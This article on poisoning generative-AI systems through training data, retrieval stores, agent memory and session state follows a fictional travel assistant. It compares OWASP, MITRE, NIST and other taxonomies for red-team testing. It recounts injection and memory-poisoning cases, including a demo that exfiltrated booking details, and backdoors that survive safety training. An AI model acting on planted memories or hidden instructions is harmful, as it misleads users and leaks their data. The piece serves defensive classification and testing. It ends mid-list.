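# Data, Memory and State Poisoning in Generative-AI Red Teaming

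## Where a language-model system stores what it later acts on

Data, memory and state poisoning are attacks in which someone plants content to change how a generative-AI system behaves later, possibly weeks later. The content may be in a model's training data, in documents the system searches, in notes an assistant keeps about its users, or in the running record of a conversation.

Red teams look for such weaknesses by attacking a system as an adversary would, within agreed limits, and reporting what worked. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on their work at Microsoft and emphasize the whole system, including the databases, filters and tools around the model.

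In a benchmark run, an evaluator gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers, often automatically. Every model gets the same tasks, so the scores are easy to compare, but a benchmark only measures harms that its builders already had in mind. A red team instead picks a particular product and a particular attacker to imitate, then tries whatever might work, which takes much more human effort. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, covers automated tests and excludes red teaming. A weakness that a red team finds can become an item in the next benchmark.

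Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. For example, a fictional assistant books business trips for employees of one engineering firm. It chats with travellers, searches the firm's travel policy, reads hotel and airline web pages, makes bookings and keeps notes on each traveller. If the harm is that the firm pays a supplier nobody approved, a red team would look for places where a false claim about suppliers could be stored and acted on by the assistant a month later.

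### Four places where content can persist

A language model produces an answer from its weights, the numbers set by training, and its context window, the text it can read while answering. The context window contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and anything the surrounding software has copied in. The model keeps nothing from one answer to the next, so anything the software stores outside the weights can affect a later answer only if it is copied into the context window.

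Content enters the weights through training, which usually runs in stages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a typical sequence that starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. NIST cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. Fine-tuning then uses a far smaller set of good example answers. After that, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the original model is trained further towards answers the second model scores highly.

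Different people can write to the data at each stage. Anyone whose web page is scraped can write to pretraining data, and NIST notes that an attacker can buy some of the web domains on a dataset's published list of addresses and replace their content. Feedback data may come from many people by design. The travel firm's own fine-tuning set, perhaps transcripts of old bookings, is open to a smaller group: staff, contractors, and any traveller whose chats the firm reuses. *Development-time threats*, from the security-guidance nonprofit OWASP, adds tampering in storage, in transit and at the supplier. The firm may also buy a model that someone has already poisoned.

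An attacker who gets this far can degrade the model's ordinary answers or train in a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a topic or a situation. For the travel assistant, it might be the name of one airport. OWASP considers backdoors much harder to find than general sabotage, because testers mostly try normal inputs and the weights contain no code to review.

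Weights shape every answer, and they stay as they are until someone trains the model again. Further training may not remove a backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning, and other research in which they survived extra safety training. Filtering the data helps only before or during training. Afterwards, a developer who knows which records were bad can retrain without them, from scratch or from an earlier saved copy of the model, or can use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights to remove those records' influence. NIST describes both mainly as ways to honour requests to delete personal data. Retraining gives the firmer guarantee but takes more computation.

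The firm's travel policy changes too often to train into a model, so the assistant looks it up in a retrieval store. This is a collection of documents that software searches at run time, copying the matching passages into the context window. OWASP points out that a retrieval store steers the model's behaviour just as training data does, and so needs the same protection. However, it often has many more editors than training data. The travel desk can write to it, and so can a hotel chain whose brochures the firm imports automatically. A planted document has no effect until a search returns it, but an attacker can make that more likely by aiming its content at common queries, as described in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques. If the firm notices the document, removal is comparatively easy. It deletes or corrects the document and updates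 the search index.

Long-term memory differs from a retrieval store in who does the writing. It consists of records that the assistant itself writes about past work or users, and reads back in later sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide these records into facts (this traveller prefers aisle seats), experiences (what the assistant did last time and how it turned out) and procedures (steps to follow for a type of task). They also distinguish four routes by which a record comes into being:

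- Text in front of the model explicitly asks it to remember something.
- The system prompt contains a standing policy, such as saving anything relevant, and the model judges that some incoming content qualifies.
- The software condenses a long conversation into a summary, either because the context window is filling up or because the session is over.
- The agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure.

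None of these routes requires the attacker to access the memory. In the attacks that Dash and colleagues study, the attacker can only place content in web pages, emails, files and other material that the agent reads during its normal work, and the agent itself saves that content to memory.

Products differ in how saved records reach the model. Of the two agents in that study, HERMES copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves a record only if the agent itself runs a memory search. A false note saved in HERMES is therefore in the model's context whatever the user asks, while one saved in OpenClaw may go unread for a long time.

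Developers using Amazon's Bedrock Agents service can set how long it keeps memories, up to 365 days, according to Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Microsoft (2026) advises users to open their assistant's settings, review the saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that operators regularly sanitise memory and keep snapshots so they can restore an earlier state. Procedures can be harder to clean because some agents revise their own after each use. Dash and colleagues warn that these revisions can build on a planted step, so the harm may no longer be confined to one record that an operator can delete.

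Session state consists of the message history, running summaries, plans and saved tool results that the system carries from turn to turn within a session. If the travel assistant fetches a hotel's web page at the second turn, the page's text may well still be in the context window at the ninth. Anyone who can write to the conversation, or to something the assistant fetches during it, can write to session state.

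Session context is usually the shortest-lived of the four stores. However, MITRE's *Thread*, an entry on the poisoning of chat threads, describes effects that last for the rest of a thread, which may span several sessions. A thread may also have several participants. If a firm puts its assistant in a shared Slack channel, one person's message can affect how it answers everyone else. Starting a new thread clears these effects, except for whatever the software has already copied into long-term memory. Some systems do this copying when a session ends.

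| Place | Who can write to it | When the model uses it | How long it lasts | How to clean it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Authors of scraped pages, data and model suppliers, people who give feedback, the developer's own staff | At every answer, though a backdoor shows only with its trigger | Until someone retrains or replaces the model, and sometimes beyond further training | Retrain without the bad records, or try approximate unlearning |
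| Retrieval store | Anyone who can add or edit a document, including outside sources that the system imports | When a search returns the passage | As long as the document stays in the index | Delete or correct the document and update the index |
| Long-term memory | The assistant itself, on the basis of user messages and of outside content it reads | At the start of each session, or when the agent searches its memory | Across sessions, up to the retention limit | Delete the record, or roll back to an earlier snapshot |
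| Session state | Everyone in the conversation, plus the sources of any content the assistant fetches | At later turns, while the text or a summary of it is still in the context window | Until the session or thread ends | Start a new thread, and check what went into long-term memory |

### The four steps of a poisoning attack

Poisoning means planting content in something a system stores or learns from, so that its later behaviour changes as the attacker wants. Every case has four steps: someone, or the system itself, writes the content, the content persists, it later reaches the model, and the model acts on it.

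Dash and colleagues describe three tasks for an attacker targeting long-term memory: cause a write, control what it contains, and have the record return in a later session and influence the agent. The four-step version treats the record's survival separately, because expiry dates, summaries and later training can all remove or blur it. It also separates the record reaching the model from the model acting on it, because a model can read a false note and ignore it.

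Corvane Cars, a fictional transfer company that wants the engineering firm's business, publishes a web page about getting from the airport into town. The page falsely claims that Corvane is the firm's preferred supplier. In March an employee asks the travel assistant to summarise the page. The write happens at the end of the session, when the software has the model condense the conversation for long-term memory and the summary records the false claim as a fact about the firm. The note survives because it has no expiry date and the employee never opens the list of saved memories. In April the employee starts a new session and asks for a car to the airport. The software loads the saved notes into the context window, and the model reads the false claim and books Corvane.

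The chain could have broken at any point. The summary might have left the claim out. The note might have expired, or a memory search might have returned only the employee's hotel preferences. The model might have checked the travel policy and found that it named a different company. A tester who sees only that the final booking was correct cannot tell which of these happened, and each needs a different fix.

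The same claim could be stored in any of the other three places. In the retrieval store, it would be a line in an imported supplier list. In session state, it would be a saved search result that the assistant uses a few turns later to fill in the "car hire" step of its plan. It would enter the weights through fine-tuning transcripts in which the assistant always picks Corvane for one airport. In that last case, "reaches the model" applies only loosely, because training has already put the behaviour in the model and only the trigger arrives later.

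Companies already try something close to the Corvane trick. Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 real companies, designed to plant promotional notes in assistants' memories. The prompts were typically embedded in a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked, and reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

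### Prompt injection as a means of poisoning

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It works because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In direct injection, the attacker is the system's user. In indirect injection, a third party hides the instruction in something the system will read, and the user is often the victim.

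An injection can work without storing anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who emails a hidden instruction to output a malicious link, which an assistant then follows when it summarises the message. The instruction has to be in the context window each time this attack works, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write, as Dash and colleagues point out.

Poisoning does not need an injection either. The claim on Corvane's page was a false statement of a kind that the assistant is supposed to save, and it contained no command. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a similar scenario, in which an assistant saves a false claim about the organisation's travel support and a month later sends a stranded traveller to the wrong company. MITRE likewise allows for planted content to be either misleading information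 or hidden instructions. A filter that looks for commands is likely to miss a plain false statement.

Often, though, the content gets in through injection. Microsoft files the button campaign under prompt injection for the pre-filled request and memory poisoning for the note it tries to leave behind. In a demonstration by Unit 42, injection happened twice, once when the system wrote the memory and again when it loaded it. The researchers built a travel-booking assistant on Bedrock Agents and had it read a malicious web page. Hidden text on the page altered the system's end-of-session summary, which went into that user's long-term memory. In the next session, the software placed the memory among the system instructions, and the model followed it and sent the user's booking details to an outside server. The researchers had left Amazon's optional guardrails off, and Amazon says that turning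 them on protects against this attack. Once the summary was in memory, taking the web page down would not have removed it.

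## How published guidance defines and divides the category

A red team that finds the false note about Corvane Cars has to file it under a heading, and the documents testers cite offer several. Companies map their controls, test suites and security questionnaires to these headings, so a weakness that no single heading clearly covers can go untested.

### OWASP's red-teaming manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October, is the newest of the documents. It divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers models, applications, agents and multimodal interfaces, which accept images or sound as well as text.

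OWASP had a draft open for public comment by 1 July. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the draft, describes each phase. Testers first agree on objectives and rules of engagement. They then gather clues about the target, for instance by inferring which family of models it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests. Next they map every point where someone could reach or influence the system, and apply known lists of threats to the map to produce a test plan. For the travel assistant, a map that left out the end-of-session summary would miss the route that Corvane's claim took into memory.

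NeuralTrust places the poisoning of training data and retrieval stores in the Exploitation phase, where the attacks begin. The same phase covers prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), model extraction, and attacks hidden in images, audio or generated code. Corrupting an agent's memory comes one phase later, under Persistence & Escalation. In that phase, testers check whether the attacker's influence survives after the chat ends, for example in saved notes or connected tools, and whether the attacker can make the system exceed its permissions.

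Penetration testers, who break into ordinary computer systems with the owner's permission, similarly separate gaining access from keeping it. This division fits Unit 42's demonstration on the travel-booking assistant well, since the malicious web page gave the attacker access and the altered summary maintained it. It fits planted documents less well, because a false line in the engineering firm's supplier list also outlasts the session in which someone added it, as does a backdoor in the weights. A team that tests documents only during Exploitation might check whether the assistant repeats the false line immediately, but not whether it still does so a week later.

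NeuralTrust's description has no separate phase for session state. The closest match is Echo Chamber, a jailbreak that the draft gives as an example in its appendix. Over several turns, the attacker gets the model to refer back to its own earlier replies until its safety filters weaken. All the planted material is in the message history, so the attack needs no saved memory or document. NeuralTrust developed the technique and has an obvious interest in publicising it.

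NeuralTrust described the July draft, so details may differ in the October release. Neither NeuralTrust's account nor OWASP's summary of the finished manual uses "data, memory and state poisoning" as a heading.

OWASP published the manual's predecessor, the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, in January 2025. The guide's four phases cover the model, how a developer has implemented it, the whole system and behaviour at run time. The guide defines data poisoning as the manipulation of training data, which would exclude the Corvane note. Both documents still appear on OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project page, so a tester who cites "the OWASP guide" needs to specify which one.

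### From training data to agent memory

The 2025 guide's narrow definition has older roots. In July 2023, Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, described the work of Google's red team and listed six common types of attack:

- prompt attacks
- training data extraction
- backdooring the model
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err
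- data poisoning
- exfiltration, or theft of the model

None of Google's six attack types is named for memory or retrieval. Google lists backdoors and data poisoning separately, which makes sense because an attacker who can edit the model file can install a backdoor without changing any training data.

OWASP published its first Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications in the same year. The list ranks the risks that a community of security specialists considers most serious, and Training Data Poisoning ranked third in the 2023 version. In the next edition, dated November 2024 and labelled 2025, OWASP renamed the entry and moved it to fourth. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning as manipulating pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases.

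An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. Many retrieval stores compare the embedding of a query with those of the stored passages and return the closest matches. OWASP brought part of retrieval into its poisoning entry by adding embedding data to the definition.

The same OWASP edition also gave retrieval its own entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, which covers flaws in how a system generates, stores or retrieves embeddings. Someone could exploit these flaws to insert harmful content, steer the model's output or read information they should not see. The entry refers, somewhat oddly, to "malicious actions (intentional or unintentional)". An employee who uploads last year's travel policy by mistake can cause wrong answers, but calling this poisoning would be confusing because nobody has planted anything for an attacker's benefit.

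OWASP covered agents' notes in separate documents. Its *Agentic AI* guidance of February 2025 lists memory poisoning as threat T1 and defines it to include both short-term and long-term memory. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, lists Memory & Context Poisoning as the sixth entry, ASI06. The entry covers information that an agent keeps, retrieves or reuses, including conversation summaries and retrieval stores, but not one-off prompts, which fall under the prompt injection entry in the LLM list.

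By the end of 2025, then, a tester could plausibly file one planted document under LLM04, LLM08 or ASI06.

### The 2026 Top 10 and its border with agents

OWASP (2026) moved Data and Model Poisoning to LLM05 and widened its scope again in the edition released on 3 August. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a detailed summary by Respan, which sells red-teaming software, the category now covers poisoning wherever a system ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, from pretraining to the distribution of finished models. OWASP also added fine-tuning subversion, in which someone uses the tuning process to remove a model's safety behaviour or install a trigger.

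Vector and Embedding Weaknesses moved to LLM09. The category can apply wherever a system selects content for the model by comparing embeddings. That includes semantic caches, which reuse earlier answers for similar questions, and some agents' memories. OWASP separates these weaknesses from prompt injection because many of them can be exploited even when the retrieved passage contains no instruction.

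Much of LLM09 covers risks other than poisoning, such as a shared store returning another customer's documents or an attacker reconstructing private text from its embedding. It overlaps with poisoning when an attacker words a planted document so that its embedding is close to those of common queries.

Respan and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* both report that the 2026 list's entry on prompt injection, LLM01, now covers injections that persist in memory. OWASP defines prompt injection loosely, as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The input need not come from the user and may arrive through persistent memory, retrieved content or tool output. Taken literally, the definition would cover even Corvane's plain false claim.

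OWASP assigns risks to its two lists according to the model's role. The LLM Top 10 applies while the model is a component inside an application. Once the model becomes an actor, with tools it can call, memory that persists between sessions and downstream consequences, the risk moves to the agentic list. Many real incidents fall on the border, and Respan reports that OWASP advises reading both lists.

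The travel assistant makes bookings and keeps notes, so it counts as an actor under this rule, and the Corvane note belongs under ASI06. If the web page had contained a hidden command, a tester could add LLM01. If the assistant searches its notes by embedding and the claim's wording pushed it to the top of the results, LLM09 would also apply. Doctored fine-tuning transcripts clearly fall under LLM05. The false line in the supplier list is harder to place. LLM05 now extends to retrieval and ASI06 includes retrieval stores, so two competent testers could file it differently and both cite OWASP's text.

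Entry numbers can be misleading because their meanings change between editions. LLM04 was Data and Model Poisoning in the 2025 edition but is Supply Chain in the 2026 edition. LLM08 used to be the vector entry and is now Hidden Context Exposure, which covers leaks of system prompts and other background text. Respan advises testers to record the edition alongside every number.

Poisoning's drop from fourth place to fifth is weak evidence about how common it is. For the 2026 ranking, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a community vote counted for the rest. If OWASP had used incident counts alone, prompt injection would have fallen from first place to outside the top ten. The project's leaders think that teams defend against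 prompt injection so heavily that few clear cases reach a public database.

Incident counts could also understate poisoning because users of a model with a backdoor have nothing to report until the trigger appears.

Respan also points out that the entries require different levels of access. Anyone who can chat with an agent can find some weaknesses, but testing for Data and Model Poisoning requires knowing how the developer builds the system, where it keeps approved models and how data gets in. A red team with only a chat window therefore cannot rule out LLM05, and Respan recommends reporting any category the team could not reach as untested.

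### MITRE, NIST and the guides for agents

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue comes closest to giving each of the four stores its own entry. Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) covers training data, and RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) covers the stores used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers with the help of retrieved documents. AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) has two sub-entries, Memory and Thread, which correspond to long-term memory and session state.

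MITRE also links each technique to the attacker's goals. It lists both retrieval and context poisoning under Persistence, whereas OWASP's draft manual, as NeuralTrust describes it, puts retrieval poisoning one phase earlier. A finding about a planted document can therefore be "exploitation" in one report and "persistence" in another, even if the tester did the same thing. ATLAS describes attackers' methods but doesn't give test procedures, so a red team using it must still design the tests.

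NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, reserves its main poisoning classes for attacks on training. For generative AI, it places data poisoning and model poisoning under supply-chain attacks, and it discusses poisoned retrieval stores under indirect prompt injection. It has no separate class for long-term memory. A tester who follows NIST would probably report the Corvane note as an indirect injection and mention its persistence in the description.

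The 2025 *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides these attacks differently. Two of its twelve categories are relevant here. Knowledge base poisoning covers training data, outside data sources and internal storage, so it combines the two stores that NIST separates. Memory and context manipulation covers what an agent remembers and how well the system keeps sessions separate.

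The Cloud Security Alliance has since used that guide to assess PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for automated red teaming, in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026). The paper includes memory poisoning among the critical scenarios, alongside tool misuse, role escalation, goal manipulation and multi-agent attacks. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failures in agentic systems has separate entries for memory poisoning and knowledge base poisoning, and illustrates the former with an experiment on an email assistant.

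Testers also cite the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), which mainly covers how to run an exercise. The Institute issued version 1.10 on 31 March 2025, so references to version 1.00 are out of date.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and MITRE and the EU's AI Act. Testers can use it to translate their findings for clients who use a different framework, but they have to categorize each finding first. For example, they would still need to decide whether the false line in the supplier list was LLM05 or ASI06.

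### Validation and security testing in the AI Exchange

The documents above mostly disagree about names and groupings. The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate reference work from the same nonprofit, instead raises the question of whether looking for a poisoned model is part of security testing.

The OWASP AI Exchange sorts threats partly by when they arise. It lists data poisoning as a development-time threat, along with tampering with a model in the development environment and poisoned models from a supplier. OWASP's *5. AI security testing* assigns detecting whether poisoning has permanently altered a model to validation, in which developers also check that the model works correctly and that its performance has not drifted over time. AI security testing has the narrower task of trying attacks through the model's input, such as prompt injection. It complements conventional security testing within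 a wider red-teaming effort.

This division is practical because the people who validate a model often have its training records and earlier versions to compare it with, while an outside red team may have neither. However, normal inputs rarely reveal a backdoor, so a company that follows the AI Exchange needs to ask its validators explicitly to search for one. Otherwise, the validators and the red team may each assume that the other has done it.

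Planted memories fall under security testing. OWASP notes that an input attack may first need a conventional attack to plant manipulated information, for example in part of the system's memory. This description fits a break-in to the database that holds an assistant's notes. It fits the attacks studied by Dash and colleagues less well, because there the agent saves the record itself. A test plan limited to break-ins would miss those attacks.

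In a newer version of the same page, OWASP addresses agents directly. It names persistent memory poisoning among the main threats that go beyond single-turn testing and refers testers to the Cloud Security Alliance guide, on which the AI Exchange collaborated.

The AI Exchange groups the stores differently for defence. Its augmentation data integrity control protects the material that software adds to a model's input at run time, including retrieved documents. OWASP's *2. Input threats* connects this control to persistent memory poisoning and to state that carries over between sessions. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* extends it to the stores where an agent keeps its plans while running. The control therefore covers retrieval documents, memories and saved plans, but not training data. This is the closest of these schemes to a joint heading for the three stores outside the weights, although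 it is a heading for defenders rather than a category of test.

### Where each document files the four stores

In the table, "none" means the document has no separate category for that store. A finding may still fit under a broader heading.

| Document | Training data | Retrieval documents | Long-term memory | Session state | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP red-teaming manual, as NeuralTrust describes the July 2026 draft | Exploitation | Exploitation | Persistence & Escalation | None; Echo Chamber is an example in the appendix | A phase for session state |
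| OWASP red-teaming guide, January 2025 | Data poisoning | Outside its definition of data poisoning | Outside that definition | Outside that definition | Poisoning of anything but training data, under that name |
| OWASP LLM Top 10, 2026 | LLM05 | LLM05; LLM09 where the flaw is in the search | LLM01 for injections that persist; LLM09 for memory searched by embedding | LLM01, for example through tool output | Risks of the model as an actor, which go to the agentic list |
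| OWASP agentic guidance: T1 and ASI06 | None in these two entries | ASI06 | T1 and ASI06 | T1 as short-term memory; ASI06 for retained context | Poisoning of the model's weights |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0020 | AML.T0070 | AML.T0080, Memory | AML.T0080, Thread | Test procedures |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Data poisoning, under supply-chain attacks | Indirect prompt injection | None | None | A class for planted memories |
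| Cloud Security Alliance agentic guide, 2025 | Knowledge base poisoning | Knowledge base poisoning | Memory and context manipulation | Memory and context manipulation | Models used outside an agent |
| Microsoft agentic taxonomy, 2025 | None | Knowledge base poisoning | Memory poisoning | None | A separate entry for session state |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Development-time threat; validation looks for the effects | Augmentation data integrity | Augmentation data integrity | Augmentation data integrity, for stored plans and state carried between sessions | The search for lasting changes to a model, as part of security testing |

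## Whether these attacks belong under one heading

The guides classify poisoned documents differently partly because they differ on whether planting content in training data, retrieval stores, memories and sessions is one kind of attack or several. A joint heading puts all four stores into the same test plan, while separate headings make it easier to send each problem to the people who can fix it.

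### Reasons to group them

In all of these attacks, someone plants content that takes effect later. The definition in *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memories, requires the attacker to inject the content in one turn and the agent to do harm in another. At the benchmark's hardest level, the planted record does nothing until a particular task comes up, such as a month-end report. A backdoor in a model's weights similarly stays inactive until its trigger appears. An unrelated paper on attacks, also titled *MemPoison* (2026), calls its planted memories backdoors, although they leave the weights unchanged.

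An attack belongs in this group if the system itself has kept the attacker's content, and delay alone is not enough. A scammer's email can sit in an inbox for a week before an assistant reads its hidden instruction, but most testers would call that ordinary indirect injection. An agent with a memory, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, can reuse what it took from an interaction after the original input has gone. Some cases remain arguable, since an inbox that the assistant searches is close to a retrieval store. The argument for including session state is also weak, since the delay may be a single turn.

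A second reason to group these attacks is that systems often trust content because of where it is stored. Dash and colleagues observe that agents retrieve long-term memories without verifying their origin. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes a case Cisco found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer copied a code repository and approved the agent's suggestion to install some missing packages. A malicious payload then reached the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments). Through the memory it influenced the system prompt, so a single approval could affect later sessions in other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt.

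That fix reduced the trust without removing the memory, so the trust was a design choice and will vary between products. Testers can measure it by forging a document's author, date or source and checking whether the system then gives the document more weight, as OWASP's *AI security testing* suggests. The argument applies only loosely to training data. A model cannot treat its own weights as untrusted, so it is the developer who misplaced trust by accepting the data for training.

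The most practical reason to group these attacks is that single-session tests can miss them. Pillar Security's *Untested Memory Persistence Attacks* describes a red team that tests one session at a time while a poisoned shared store passes a malicious instruction to every later session. Pillar Security maps this one risk to ASI06 and to the 2025 entries for data poisoning and vector weaknesses, in effect putting them under one heading. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor also make stateful testing a baseline requirement for advanced agents.

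The claim about single sessions is too strong if taken literally. A tester who happens to type the trigger can expose a backdoor in one session, and poisoned session state causes harm before the session ends. But a test that plants something, checks the next answer and stops can miss any of the four kinds of attack. OWASP warns that resistance in a single turn does not predict how a system will behave over a whole session. This narrower argument applies to every store and is the best one for a joint heading.

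### Reasons to keep them apart

These attacks require very different kinds of access. Poisoning a fine-tuning set may require a way into the developer's data pipeline, whereas MINJA, an attack covered in the survey, planted lasting malicious records just by sending an agent queries. MITRE adds that someone with a user's stolen API keys could write directly into any of that user's threads. Separate headings wouldn't sort the attacks by access, however, because the survey's list of attacks on memory alone includes some that need only queries and others that need write access to a document collection. Each finding therefore needs to state the access required, whatever its heading.

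The attacks also differ in how much effort they take. Automation Switch's *How AI agent memory gets poisoned* quotes Microsoft's view that the barrier to planting promotional memories is now "as low as installing a plugin". For testers, repeating a memory attack may need only a reset memory and two sessions, but repeating an attack on fine-tuning data needs another training run. A team will therefore have far fewer trials for some stores than for others, and a single success rate for all these attacks would mean very little.

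These attacks also leave different evidence. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging the source, writer and time of each memory write, plus a hash (a short fingerprint) or summary of the content, so investigators can reconstruct what happened. With a retrieval store, a tester can inspect the passages a search returns before the model sees them. With weights, the tester can only compare the model's behaviour with and without the trigger, or compare it to the behaviour of an earlier version.

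Different specialists handle different parts of this work. OWASP places data poisoning in the engineering environment, where data and model engineers are in charge. In its testing guidance, it asks for search engineers on retrieval tests, because many failures there come from broken permissions or faulty document parsers, and for machine-learning experts on agent tests. But attacks can cross these boundaries. In OWASP's example, an attacker breaks into a training database to plant a backdoor and later triggers it through the model's input. OWASP therefore recommends that penetration testers and AI security testers work together.

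The most serious objection to a joint heading is that these attacks need different repairs. An engineer who reads "poisoning" in a report cannot tell whether to delete a stored note or retrain a model.

Poisoned data can be hard to remove, however. *MemoryDojo* (2026), another benchmark, separates persistence, where the original entry remains, from propagation, where the agent acts on the entry and writes new notes that also contain the poison. Deleting the original leaves those notes in place. At the middle level of the *MemPoison* benchmark, the attacker splits the payload across several records that each look plausible, so there is no single bad record to find. In the other *MemPoison* paper, attacks using a planted memory still succeeded at a high rate after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue, whether the system was merging, updating or forgetting memories. Even for a retrieval store,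 OWASP tells testers to check that deleting a source document also removes it from the index and any cache.

Cleaning up all of this can be tedious, but it doesn't require a training run, so the repairs do differ. A red team can reasonably put "data, memory and state poisoning" on one line of its test plan, as long as it files each finding under the store that needs cleaning.

### Seven borderline cases

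Most findings are quick to classify using the four steps (write, persist, reach the model, act). The cases below are harder, usually because the content has passed through more than one place.

An employee asks the assistant to summarize Corvane's poisoned web page, which it reads once, and the answer repeats that Corvane is the firm's preferred supplier. Nothing had to persist, so this is an ordinary context effect, or prompt injection if the page contained a command. If the saved page steers a booking several turns later, it is session-state poisoning. MITRE would file an instruction that lasts like this under Thread. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026), an explainer from a company that sells agent-memory software, instead treats prompt injection as lasting until the session ends, which would leave the later booking under LLM01. MITRE notes that larger context windows let planted instructions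 last longer, so a software update could change the classification.

If the firm imports the same page into its retrieval store, the attack becomes retrieval-store poisoning once a later search returns the page and the assistant relies on it. This holds even if the employee who imported the page meant no harm, because Corvane wrote the claim to have this effect. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers this case. OWASP's agentic threat guide leaves retrieval to the LLM Top 10, although ASI06 includes it. If the assistant had copied the claim into its own notes, the attack would fall under long-term memory. Some products keep notes and documents in the same database, so the tester may need to find out which process wrote the entry.

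An instruction file that loads at every start is harder to place. Like some memories, it lasts across sessions and reaches the model without any search, but a developer or an installer may have written it. If an attacker gets the agent to edit the file, the attack belongs under long-term memory. If a malicious package changes the file directly, the attack is better described as a supply-chain compromise with a lasting effect. OWASP's co-lead files the Claude Code case under ASI06, while TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists compromised prompts and plugins under ASI04, the supply-chain entry. Both labels are defensible for the Claude Code case, where clearing the memory would not have cleaned the hooks.

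When a conversation summary keeps an injected line, the heading depends on where the summary goes. It is session state if it only frees up space in the current conversation, and long-term memory if the software loads it in later ones. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* lists crafted content summarised into memory as one pattern of ASI06. A tester who can't see where the summary went can use MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, the parent category of both Memory and Thread. A false line in a summary may also have no attacker behind it. In the *MemPoison* experiments on merging memories, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.81, mainly because model-written summaries blurred or invented details. The tester therefore needs the original conversation as evidence that someone planted the line.

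Poisoning a model through chat logs used for fine-tuning involves two writes. The attacker's messages first go into a log that the model may never read, and training later carries their influence into the weights. Once that happens, the attack is training-data poisoning, or LLM05 in OWASP's 2026 list. Before training, the tester has found only a route for poisoning, and deleting the messages closes it. If the assistant can also search its old chats, the same messages may poison its memory immediately, and the tester has two findings. The AI Exchange's category of development-time threats fits awkwardly because the attacker used the chat window and never touched the development environment.

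A tool description is text that explains to the model what a tool does and how to call it. Tampering with the description of the travel assistant's booking tool can have effects that last for months, but it changes none of the four stores. MITRE lists this attack separately under persistence, as *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*. OWASP divides the problem between supply-chain compromise and abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools, whereas NeuralTrust describes a draft manual that puts corrupted tools and corrupted memory in the same phase. Supply chain is probably the most useful heading, because the repair is to restore a trusted version of the tool. If the description is sound but a result from the tool contains a planted claim, the tester should treat that result like the web page.

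The last case is a false preference that the user really stated. A traveller tells the assistant to use Corvane because she wrongly believes the firm has approved it, and the assistant saves this. All four steps are present, but this is an error and not poisoning, like the outdated travel policy that an employee uploads by mistake. It would be poisoning if Corvane had tricked her into pasting a prepared request, which Automation Switch lists among the routes Microsoft observed, or if the traveller were the attacker. OWASP describes an attacker who keeps repeating a false pricing rule until a travel agent's memory lists chartered flights as free. The saved record may look the same in all three cases, because users control this kind of memory through normal conversation, as MITRE's *Memory* explains. OWASP's threat T1 requires someone to exploit the memory, but its 2025 vector entry does not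 require intent, so the guidance does not settle whether poisoning must be deliberate.

### A rule for classifying a finding

A tester can place most findings by answering these questions in order:

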